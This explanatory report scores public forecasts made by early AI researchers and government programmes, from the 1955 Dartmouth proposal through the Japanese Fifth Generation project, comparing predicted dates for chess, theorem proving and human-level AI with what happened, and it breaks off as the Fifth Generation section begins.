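# How accurate were AGI builders before deep learning about their own progress?

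## Which projects and forecasts count, and how to score them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Older authors wrote of "human-level" or "truly intelligent" machines and meant much the same. Researchers have been trying to build one since the mid-1950s. Until the early 2010s, most of them wrote down knowledge and rules of reasoning for a computer to apply. A number of them publicly predicted what their programs would be able to do and by what year. Most of those years have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with the results.

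The main reason to score old AGI forecasts is to help judge present ones. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that some leaders of top AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. A common reply is that people in AI have always made such forecasts and have always been wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read many old forecasts in their original texts, partly to find out how strong that reply is. The answer depends on which forecasts one counts and what one calls a failure, and neither is obvious.

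AGI has no single agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or closely related concepts now in use. In one survey they cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Full automation also requires people to put the machines to work, which explains some of the 69-year gap, but a good part of it seems to come from the phrasing. So the first rule for scoring old forecasts is to judge them against the goal the forecasters named, not a modern one that sounds similar.

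### Rules, networks and the year 2012

Symbolic AI is built from explicit facts, rules and search procedures that people write, with little learning from data. For example, a programmer types in the fact "Rex is a dog" and the rule "if X is a dog, then X has four legs", and the program combines them to print "Rex has four legs". If Rex has lost a leg, the output is wrong until somebody types in an exception. Such programs are easy to inspect but very laborious to extend, because everything they can do comes from lines that someone wrote.

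A hybrid project combines symbolic reasoning with other methods, such as probabilistic reasoning, evolutionary algorithms or small neural networks, in one system. For example, a household robot might use a small neural network to label a camera image "cup, 80% likely", then use a hand-written planner to apply the rule "cups go in the cupboard".

Deep learning means training large, many-layered neural networks on data. To train a network to recognize cups, engineers feed it many labelled photographs, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the strengths of its internal connections until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes rules describing a cup. In earlier computer vision, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), researchers designed by hand the features a program should look for and often treated the learning algorithm as an afterthought. Neural networks already existed,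 but the same book says other machine learning methods often outperformed them between the early 1990s and 2012. A builder who chose hand-written rules in 1985 was not ignoring an alternative that clearly worked.

Most accounts trace the rise of deep learning to the 2012 ImageNet contest, a yearly competition in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, when the best error rate was 25.8%. In 2012 the only deep learning entry, AlexNet, won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning.

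The date is still a convention. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) starts the deep learning era in 2010, because speech recognition researchers had seen the method's promise sometime between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet. Its results are the same if the era starts in 2012, and two years hardly matter for forecasts that span decades. More importantly, the line separates projects by design rather than by calendar year, so a symbolic project that began in the 1980s belongs to the older record even if its builders were still making forecasts in 2015.

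The other requirement is that the builders were aiming at general intelligence, or at least presented their work as a step toward it. That excludes much successful symbolic AI. R1, a rule-based program that configured orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, but it was not an attempt at AGI. Projects from the early 1980s are harder to classify. Muehlhauser reads the excitement of those years as mostly about narrow commercial systems like R1. If that is right, their failure to meet expectations is weak evidence about how well anyone could forecast AGI. National programmes that governments announced as a way to build intelligent computers still count, even where each product was narrow, because they set written goals and dates.

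### Whose success is the forecast about?

A self-forecast is a builder's prediction of what their own project will achieve. A field forecast is a prediction of when anyone will reach a goal, by any method. People who collect old predictions often mix the two, but the same person can be bad at one and good at the other.

Suppose the head of a small company makes two forecasts at a conference in 1990. The self-forecast is that the company's program, built from hand-written rules of grammar and pronunciation, will take dictation as well as a professional typist by 2005. The field forecast is that someone will be selling a program that can do this by 2020. The company runs out of money in 1999, with a program that copes with one speaker in a quiet room. In 2017 another firm releases a neural network that does the whole job. The self-forecast failed completely, and the field forecast came true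 three years before its deadline. A historian could make the speaker look like a crank by quoting only the self-forecast, or a visionary by quoting only the field forecast. An investor in 1990 needed the self-forecast to be true, while a young typist choosing a career had more use for the field forecast.

Conditional forecasts, which hold only if something else happens, make it harder to decide which forecasts count and how to score them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats every plan as a conditional forecast that the plan will succeed if somebody carries it out. A grant proposal is therefore a conditional forecast, and the condition is usually that the project gets funded.

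Conditions can make a forecast hard to refute. In a 1959 report, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that it came within the next hundred years. That gives a range of 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. Read strictly, the guess is wrong only if the brain arrives after 1989 but before 2059, even though it already looks like a miss. If the brain doesn't arrive by 2059, the condition fails and the guess is never tested.

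### Five outcomes and a ratio

Five verdicts are enough for nearly all the old forecasts:

- *Met on time.* The project reached the stated goal by the stated date.
- *Met late by the same project.* The same team or its successors got there after the date, with recognisably the same design.
- *Met later by others with other methods.* This is the dictation company's fate.
- *Not met.* The date has passed and nobody has reached the goal.
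- *Cannot be scored.* The wording, the lack of evidence or an unfulfilled condition leaves no fair verdict.

If a team reaches its goal only after abandoning its original method, the third verdict fits better than the second, because the forecast was a bet on the method as much as on the people. For a forecast about the whole field, the second and third verdicts both become "late", because everyone in the field counts as part of the project.

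The slippage ratio separately measures how late a goal was reached. It is the time the goal took divided by the time the forecaster predicted. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the forecast, so the ratio is 4.

For a goal that nobody has reached, the ratio is only a minimum. If a builder in 1986 promised a result in ten years, the ratio is at least 4 if the result is still missing in 2026, and at least 5 if it is still missing in 2036. The minimum understates the failure of dead projects, since a company that closed in 1999 will never deliver and no finite ratio can reflect that. The ratio also penalizes delays more heavily when the promised time was short. A one-year job that takes three years scores 3, while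 a twenty-year job that takes forty scores only 2, despite being twenty years late instead of two. When others reach the goal, the ratio measures how far the builder misjudged the field, so a low ratio is not evidence that the builder's own project did well.

Verdicts should rest on what the forecaster wrote or said at the time. Armstrong and colleagues insist on this because people unconsciously edit their memories and come to believe they were right. They apply the rule to sceptics too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI research in 1965, later denied that he had called its goals impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this denial because Dreyfus strongly suggested in 1965 that progress was close to a limit.

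Scores also depend heavily on who does the grading. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book with predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers grade them, allowing two years' grace. Of the 531 gradings, 27% were true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false; the volunteers could not classify the other 11%. About 42% were therefore true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues consider impressive for such specific predictions. Assessments that Kurzweil had commissioned counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct (94%), or 127 of 147 (86%) in another count. A second, less careful group of outside volunteers graded more harshly than the first, which suggests that such grading is noisy, but not nearly enough to explain the gap between 42% and 94%. A builder's own account of having met a milestone therefore needs support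 from someone else.

A scale from true to false is a poor fit for AGI projects, because "false" covers both a goal that the team reached two years late and one that nobody has reached in fifty years. The scale works for predictions that all fall due in the same year.

Weather forecasters use a finer measure, the Brier score, from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It averages the squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90% to an event that didn't happen would score 0.81 for that forecast in the version most people now use. Brier's original formula doubles the figure.

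Brier's score is useful because forecasters gain nothing, on average, by claiming more certainty than they have. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". But the score requires probabilities, which early AI builders seldom gave. When Simon said that a computer "will" be champion, he could have meant 99% or 60%. Good came closer than most in 1965, when he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build a machine far surpassing any human intellect within the twentieth century. Even that phrase covers any probability above 50%. No such machine had appeared by the end of 2000, so his forecast scores somewhere between 0.25, the score for saying 50%, and 1, the worst possible.

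### Traps in the record

Misquotation is the easiest problem to fix. Muehlhauser often found that later books and articles did not match the original texts, and Minsky denied having given the most famous timetable, which *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970. Accurate quotations can mislead too. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the next sentence, he listed jobs in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have had a human-level machine in mind. This seems a little too generous, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do all of them, and Simon used the words "technologically" and "economically" to separate the two claims. The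 context shows that Simon was not predicting mass unemployment by 1980, but he was still predicting that machines would be able to do any human work by then.

Vague goals are a more common problem, and archive work can't fix them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at forecasts on all kinds of subjects made at least ten years ahead. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score (the true figure was about 370). A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is hard to score because it is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else. Very wide ranges also make forecasts hard to score. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told a reporter in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years", so his forecast can't be shown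 to be too optimistic until 2477.

One remedy for a vague claim is to restate it in a form that could turn out false. Armstrong and colleagues recommend this, but warn that people are tempted to strengthen claims they dislike and soften claims they like. A safer rule, which Muehlhauser also allows, is to score a vague forecast only if every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict. More AI forecasts can be scored this way than one might expect. For example, "as intelligent as a person by 1980" is very imprecise, but it is wrong on any reasonable reading.

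Some forecasts depend on conditions that nobody checks. If a builder says "ten years, with enough funding" and never names a sum, any failure can later be blamed on the funders. If the builder named a sum and received it, the forecast can be scored like any other. If the money did not come, the forecast cannot be scored, but that doesn't mean the lack of money explains the failure. Often nobody went back to check the forecast at all. Even for the best-known long-range forecasting studies that Muehlhauser found, the people who ran or funded them had apparently never checked how accurate the forecasts were.

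So far, a forecast of AGI's arrival date can be proved wrong only if it was too early. A forecast of AGI by 1985, for example, resolved as a miss at the end of that year. Sarma and colleagues are therefore only half right when they write that no forecasts of AGI have resolved because AGI has not arrived. Somebody who said in 1970 that AGI would come in 2100 may also prove badly wrong, but nobody can tell yet. Until AGI arrives, every resolved forecast of its arrival date will be too early, whether forecasters as a group leaned early or were scattered evenly around the truth. Forecasts of smaller goals, like chess or translation, do not have this defect, so they deserve more weight.

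Finally, people remember bold forecasts and forget cautious ones, which may rarely have been published. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would move, and suggests that researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a co-organiser of the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, did write about it. He was asked, in effect, what to do if machines became smarter than people and started to take over. He answered in 1963 that this bridge was "a long way in the future" and that people might never come to it. Few popular histories quote that line. A failure rate computed from the famous forecasts therefore covers only people who chose to make dated public promises, and it probably overstates how wrong the average researcher of the time was.

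## Public statements by the founders, 1955 to 1972

Most of the famous early forecasts came from a few people. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, the designer of the IBM 701 computer, organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Herbert Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell brought a working program to it. All of them had built machines or programs, or proved theorems about them, so they were as close to experts as the new field had.

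### One summer at Dartmouth

The earliest of these forecasts is in a grant application. In August 1955 the four organisers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring ten people to Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) listed seven topics, including language, neuron nets, abstraction and self-improvement. The organisers expected that a well-chosen team working together for one summer could make "a significant advance" on at least one of them.

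The proposal's claim is much weaker than the usual retelling, in which ten men expected to solve intelligence between June and August. The personal research plans attached to it are even more cautious. Rochester wanted a machine that showed originality, and wrote that it was not clear "how many years or generations it would take". Shannon planned to start with very simple artificial environments and advance in easy stages. Minsky came closest to predicting his own progress by a specific date. He hoped to have a design nearly ready to program by the summer of 1956, for a learning machine that built an internal model of its surroundings.

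The summer did not go to plan. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that some invitees never came, that most of the others stayed for short periods, and that "there was no real joint work". Nobody wrote a report. Only two groups had results from running programs: Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw, and Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers. McCarthy and Minsky "had theories". Minsky's learning machine seems to have led to nothing, and Moor reports in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2006) that Minsky gave up his work on neural nets because other approaches looked more promising.

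The 1956 Dartmouth workshop did lead to some useful work. Minsky suggested a program that would prove geometry theorems by checking each step against a diagram, and Herbert Gelernter had built one at IBM by 1959. McCarthy developed Lisp from Newell, Simon and Shaw's idea of list processing, and it was the main programming language of AI for decades. He still called the workshop's direct scientific result "meager", though perhaps no more so than that of many conferences.

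In the proposal, the organisers forecast an advance on at least one problem if the group worked together. The group did not work together, so strictly the forecast can't be scored. Armstrong and colleagues judge the proposal's predictions to have been very wrong because nobody had completed the tasks it named even by 2014. That is too harsh, since the organisers had forecast only an advance.

McCarthy gave more than one explanation for the disappointment. In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), he mainly blamed the participants for sticking to their own research, but also the foundation for paying only half of what he had asked for. The money can't have mattered much, because in 1987 he doubted that the group even spent the $7,500 it received. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, he said at a 2006 conference that the main reason was that AI was "harder than we thought".

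The proposal's account of the main obstacle has proved less accurate than its timetable. McCarthy and his co-authors wrote that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of computers, rather than the computers' capacity. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory (about nine kilobytes). As Armstrong and colleagues point out, anyone who thought such machines were nearly big enough had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. In 1961 Minsky still thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. The methods that eventually worked needed vastly more computing power than either machine had.

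### Simon's four predictions

Newell and Simon spent only a few days at Dartmouth, but McCarthy remembered them as the stars of the show. They presented the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs using heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a solution but don't guarantee one. According to Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, it proved 38 of the 52 theorems its makers gave it from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. One of its proofs was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected an article about that proof because it listed the program as a co-author.

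On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk as their joint work, *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Operations research used mathematics to plan things like production schedules. Simon argued that it could handle only "well-structured" problems, which have numerical variables, a clear goal and a known method of solution. He said that most of an executive's decisions are not well-structured, and that heuristic programs would let computers handle those too.

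He had little evidence, and he admitted it. In the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he warned that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". Besides the Logic Theorist, he could cite a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors and one that played checkers fairly well. He then made four predictions for the next ten years.

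**Chess.** The first prediction was that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred computers from competing. Deep Blue fulfilled it thirty years late. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports Simon's remark that he was off by a factor of four, though it wrongly says that he had predicted a win over a grandmaster. Deep Blue won a challenge match and never held the title, but Simon's exception for the rules more or less covers that, so it is fair to credit him with the prediction.

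Deep Blue used a different method from the one Simon had expected. It examined around 200 million positions a second on special chips, whereas the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon used heuristics to pick out a few promising moves. A chess expert quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalled having laughed at the prediction because "I knew too much about chess". The expert also dated the talk to 1956, so the recollection is imperfect evidence of what anyone thought at the time.

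The second prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove" an important new mathematical theorem. When it came true depends on how strictly one interprets "discover".

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, using about 1,200 hours of computing time to check some 1,500 cases. People had devised the proof, so this hardly counts as a computer discovering and proving a theorem. In 1996 a program called EQP came closer when it proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than sixty years, after a search of about eight days. But a person had proposed the conjecture, and people had helped to simplify it first. Colton concluded that by 2002 no computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians considered important.

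By 2026, AI had proved important new theorems. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős posed the question, but the model reached the opposite answer to his, so it discovered the theorem in a fuller sense than EQP did. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

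On the strict reading, the second prediction came true 69 years after Simon made it, a ratio of 6.9. If proving someone else's conjecture counts, it came true in 1996, a ratio of 3.9. Simon gave the looser reading some support in the same talk when he described the Logic Theorist as "discovering" proofs of known theorems. Neither success came from the kind of heuristic program he built. He complained to Colton that theorem provers had largely abandoned heuristics for exhaustive methods, and the systems of 2026 are products of deep learning.

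**Music.** Simon also predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". He didn't say how many critics had to accept it or specify a test. He already had some evidence that a computer could do this, because the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing counterpoint and a "competent judge" had told him that the results were aesthetically interesting. By the 1990s a program by the composer David Cope was writing imitation Bach that fooled some listeners. The program recombined patterns from existing scores, so it is debatable how much of the music's aesthetic value came from the program. This prediction can't be scored because one can defend any date between 1957 and now as the date it came true.

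**Psychology.** The last prediction was that by 1967 most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs. This still has not happened, even though the second option made the prediction easier to meet. Computer modeling became one of several respected methods in psychology, but most theories are still verbal or statistical. This is the clearest failure of the four predictions, and the only one that depended mainly on what other researchers would choose to do.

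The press of the time was sometimes more careful than the builders. Fortune (1958) wrote that a computer might "someday" discover and prove a brand-new theorem, and gave no date. Simon never withdrew his predictions. When a philosopher asked him for the source of the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. By then, one had come true 30 years late, and a second had arguably come true 29 years late. He was right that none of the goals was fanciful, but he judged the predictions without mentioning the deadline he had given.

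Simon also said that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future". This is the closest thing in the talk to a forecast of AGI, and it has no date.

### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to achieve that range with the General Problem Solver, which they wrote in the late 1950s. Its name was more ambitious than anything they had promised for it in writing. A user described a problem as a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted operations. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked in a table for an operation that reduced that kind of difference. If it could not yet carry out the operation, it set a new goal of making the operation possible.

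Suppose you are at home and need to be at the airport. The difference is distance, and driving reduces distance. The car has a flat battery, so the new goal is to get a working one. A mechanic can provide it, so the next goal is to contact a mechanic, which you can start by picking up the telephone.

The General Problem Solver worked on logic exercises and on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Its reasoning procedure was general, but somebody had to write out the operations and the table of differences for each new kind of problem. That was often the hard part, and nobody knew how to do it for something like drafting a sick-leave policy, which Simon gave as an example of an ill-structured problem.

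Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, observed that existing programs could rival people only in restricted areas, but thought that the General Problem Solver "may remove some of the restrictions". National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* credits the program with setting the pattern for AI research for almost a decade. However, it did not become a general intelligence. According to National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell turned to the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept his early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, trace that work through several redesigns to Soar, the system he worked on for the last decade of his life. By then he had worked for more than thirty years toward a goal that Simon had described as visible in 1957.

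### Simon's twenty years

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. The much-mocked sentence appeared in a volume marking the tenth anniversary of his university's business school. The editors had asked whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985, and his answer was mostly about the division of labour. Under the principle of comparative advantage, each job goes to whoever is relatively better at it.

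Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes more of Simon's argument. Simon argued that machines had already displaced people as a source of power and in simple, repetitive work. People had kept their greatest advantage in using their brains as flexible general-purpose problem solvers, using their senses and hands flexibly, and using their legs to carry all this wherever it was needed. He thought people would do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

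Langlois, an economist who does not much admire Simon's predictions about AI, thinks that those in this essay hold up remarkably well. The passage's economic forecast, about which jobs people would keep, was good, but its technological forecast was wrong in 1980. If "any work" includes plumbing and nursing, the technological forecast is still wrong in 2026, which makes the ratio of actual to predicted time at least 3.3.

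### McCarthy's decade and Minsky's generation

McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that he did so with "the then-plausible goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade". Muehlhauser did not find a written statement of this goal by McCarthy himself, so the evidence is a second-hand account from 25 years later. It also describes a goal, which McCarthy could have set without expecting to succeed.

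The ten-year goal fits other evidence of McCarthy's views. In a public discussion in 1961, he called a sceptic's general picture of computing "almost completely false" because it took no account of how fast things were changing. If the ten-year goal was a forecast, it failed, and the ratio is at least 6.3. McCarthy became much more careful long before the end of his life. He first gave a range of "five to 500 years", and in 2006, Moor reports, he thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056.

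Minsky sounded confident in his published statements but was less definite about dates. In 1961 he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016 without seeing it happen, though this doesn't make the statement false, because he wrote only that it "may" happen.

In 1967 Minsky made a bolder prediction. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. The forecast had clearly failed by then, when the best-known achievement was a chess computer. Whether it has since come true is debatable. As of December 2026, machines have proved conjectures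 that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and it can reasonably be said that few compartments of intellect are still closed to them. On that view, the work took about twice as long as Minsky predicted, and he was wrong about the method. On a stricter view, the forecast has still not come true.

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had given a range with his 1959 guess, kept publishing new estimates. In 1962 he predicted that a machine that would set off an explosive development in science would arrive in 1978 and cost between about $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in 1994, give or take ten years. Both predictions were wrong, but with the second he publicly revised his estimate when progress disappointed him. No equally clear revision by Simon or Minsky from those years is on record.

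### Did Minsky say "three to eight years"?

On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then educate itself to genius level within months. Histories of AI have repeated the quotation ever since. Muehlhauser collected the evidence on whether Minsky said it.

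The case against the quotation is strong. Minsky denied saying it as soon as he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's direct quotes were "imaginary or completely out of context". Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, but Raphael said the team was changing computers during the whole visit and never showed Darrach anything.

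Other errors by Darrach can be confirmed without a witness. He misspelled Shakey's name as "Shaky" throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth, when it could barely navigate straight corridors.

Minsky may still have made the remark. Raphael's complaint was about the article in general, and a careless reporter can still quote a sentence correctly. Minsky also had a motive to deny the remark, because it made him look foolish. His later account of what he had believed in 1970 is weak evidence too. In an interview published in 1997, he said he had shared McCarthy's view that human-level AI would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest source that Muehlhauser could find for Minsky saying anything similar is from 1981.

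Minsky's own publications seem more useful than either man's word. In 1967 he wrote "within a generation". The quoted three to eight years would mean he had cut his estimate by well over half in three years, and nothing else he is known to have written suggests that he did. Darrach added that other researchers thought the timetable wishful and said "give us 15 years", but this also depends on his reporting. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists two years later, about three quarters of them expected human-level machines to take more than twenty years. The quotation is probably false or badly distorted, and should not count against Minsky. If he did say it, the ratio is at least 7, the worst in this group.

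### What the sceptics got right

The founders' optimism never convinced everyone, even in their own circle. At the 1961 discussion, John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Laboratories, said he was no expert on computers and then lectured on their limits. McCarthy told him he was wrong. Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person. When Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?", nobody gave him a date.

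Shannon spoke at the same event. A friend had arranged opinions about thinking machines on a spectrum, from believers on the left to sceptics on the right, and placed him "a little left of center". Shannon accepted that a computer could in principle imitate a brain, but only if somebody first described exactly what the brain does, which nobody could do. He also said that a single wrong connection usually makes a computer fail, while a brain tolerates many faulty parts, and that much of the brain works at once, while a computer does one small operation at a time.

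From this he concluded that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components performed each function together and no single component had an easily described job. He thought such a machine might be very difficult for humans to invent. This is a good description of a neural network, half a century before such networks took over both tasks. He was wrong about the need for a new type of computer, since neural networks run on ordinary digital chips. Nobody has to invent the arrangement of functions either, because training produces it.

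Shannon also made something like a dated forecast in 1963. He wrote that research on simulating nerve cells had a long-range future, but that he did not expect spectacular results "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. That forecast was correct. In the same article he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, a prediction that is too vague to score but is similar to Simon's.

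The best-known critic was an outsider, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The RAND Corporation hired him to evaluate its AI programme, which Newell and Simon headed. According to Brey (2001), the two men attacked his report vigorously, and RAND released it over their objections. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four kinds and argued that computers could be programmed for only two of them. He argued that the other two would require computers "of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing prototype was the brain.

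Dreyfus had noticed a pattern in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties, then to disappointment. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would also end in disappointment. He reasoned that people use context to resolve ambiguous sentences and recognise objects through processes they aren't aware of, so they can't write those processes down as rules. Muehlhauser, like Armstrong and colleagues, concludes that Dreyfus was largely right, and for the right reasons.

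The historian Pamela McCorduck, however, gave Muehlhauser the impression that Dreyfus was a badly informed critic whom the field was right to ignore. Seymour Papert, a close colleague of Minsky, drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with sections on whether Simon had really hidden difficulties or implied that his prediction had almost come true. Such complaints are more about whether Dreyfus was fair to Simon than about where Dreyfus thought the research was going.

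Dreyfus's main mistake was to turn a good argument about methods into a claim about digital computers, which now translate, recognise objects and cope with ambiguity. Muehlhauser charitably suggests that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. This reading fits much of the report, but not the conclusion, where Dreyfus wrote that in the long run people must think of "non-digital automata".

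It is harder to say whether a sensible reader could have known any of this in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think that people in 1965 had good grounds to doubt a philosopher with no background in computing who contradicted the experts. Muehlhauser guesses that 15 hours of reading mostly the optimists might have persuaded him, but that more than 40 hours of reading would have brought him close to the views of Shannon and Pierce. The second guess seems right, if only because Shannon had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, so readers could learn that the problem was very hard without trusting an outsider.

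### The scores

Minimum ratios run to December 2026.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955: significant advance on at least one problem | Summer 1956 | Group never worked together | Cannot be scored |
| Simon, 1957: computer is chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue, 1997 | Late, ratio 4 |
| Simon, 1957: computer discovers and proves important theorem | 1967 | Deep learning, 2026 (theorem prover, 1996, on a looser reading) | Late, ratio 6.9 (or 3.9) |
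| Simon, 1957: music of considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | No agreed test | Cannot be scored |
| Simon, 1957: most psychological theories are programs or about programs | 1967 | Never happened | Not met, at least 6.9 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 1980 | Still not all manual work | Not met, at least 3.3 |
| Minsky, 1961: machines "may" surpass us in our lifetime | None firm | "May" rules nothing out | Cannot be scored |
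| Good, 1962: machine that sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | No such machine by then or since | Not met, at least 4 |
| McCarthy, 1963, according to Moravec: fully intelligent machine | 1973 | No such machine | Not met, at least 6.3, if he forecast it |
| Shannon, 1963: no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells | 1973 to 1983 | None came | Met |
| Dreyfus, 1965: two kinds of intelligent activity need non-digital machines | None | Digital neural networks do much of both | Wrong about the machines |
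| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | 1992 to 1997 | Not by then; arguable in 2026 | Late at best, ratio about 2 |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | No such machine | Not met, at least 2.3 from the midpoint |
| *Life*, 1970, attributed to Minsky: average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | No such machine | Not counted, probably not his words |

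## Government programmes with written milestones, 1981 to 1993

In the early 1980s the governments of Japan and the United States each started a programme lasting about ten years to build more intelligent computers. Both wrote down what they expected to achieve and by when, often with numbers, so their forecasts are easier to score than almost anything the founders of AI said.

Neither the Japanese nor the American government formally promised AGI. The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project wanted computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge. The American programme, Strategic Computing, served the armed forces. In its founding plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, described computers with "human-like" abilities to plan and reason. DARPA was more modest about its robot vehicle, and expected its vision and movement to be at least "analogous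 to those found in lower animals".

Some evidence supports Muehlhauser's view that the excitement of those years was mostly about expert systems, which were narrow rule-based programs like R1. The collection of forecasts he used has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all based on extrapolating computing power. Senior researchers also warned against hype. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott worried that inflated expectations would end in an "AI Winter".

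Muehlhauser is probably right about the companies that sold expert systems. The two state programmes fit his argument less well, because their planners also wanted machines with sight, speech and language, which a general intelligence would presumably need. The programmes' results are good evidence of how well experts could predict progress on some of these abilities, though only weak evidence about AGI dates.

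### The Fifth Generation project

The Japanese planners presented their ideas at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and a new institute, ICOT, started work the next year. According to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, the central bet was that logical inference from knowledge bases would be the core of future computing, so ICOT chose logic programming, a form of symbolic AI.

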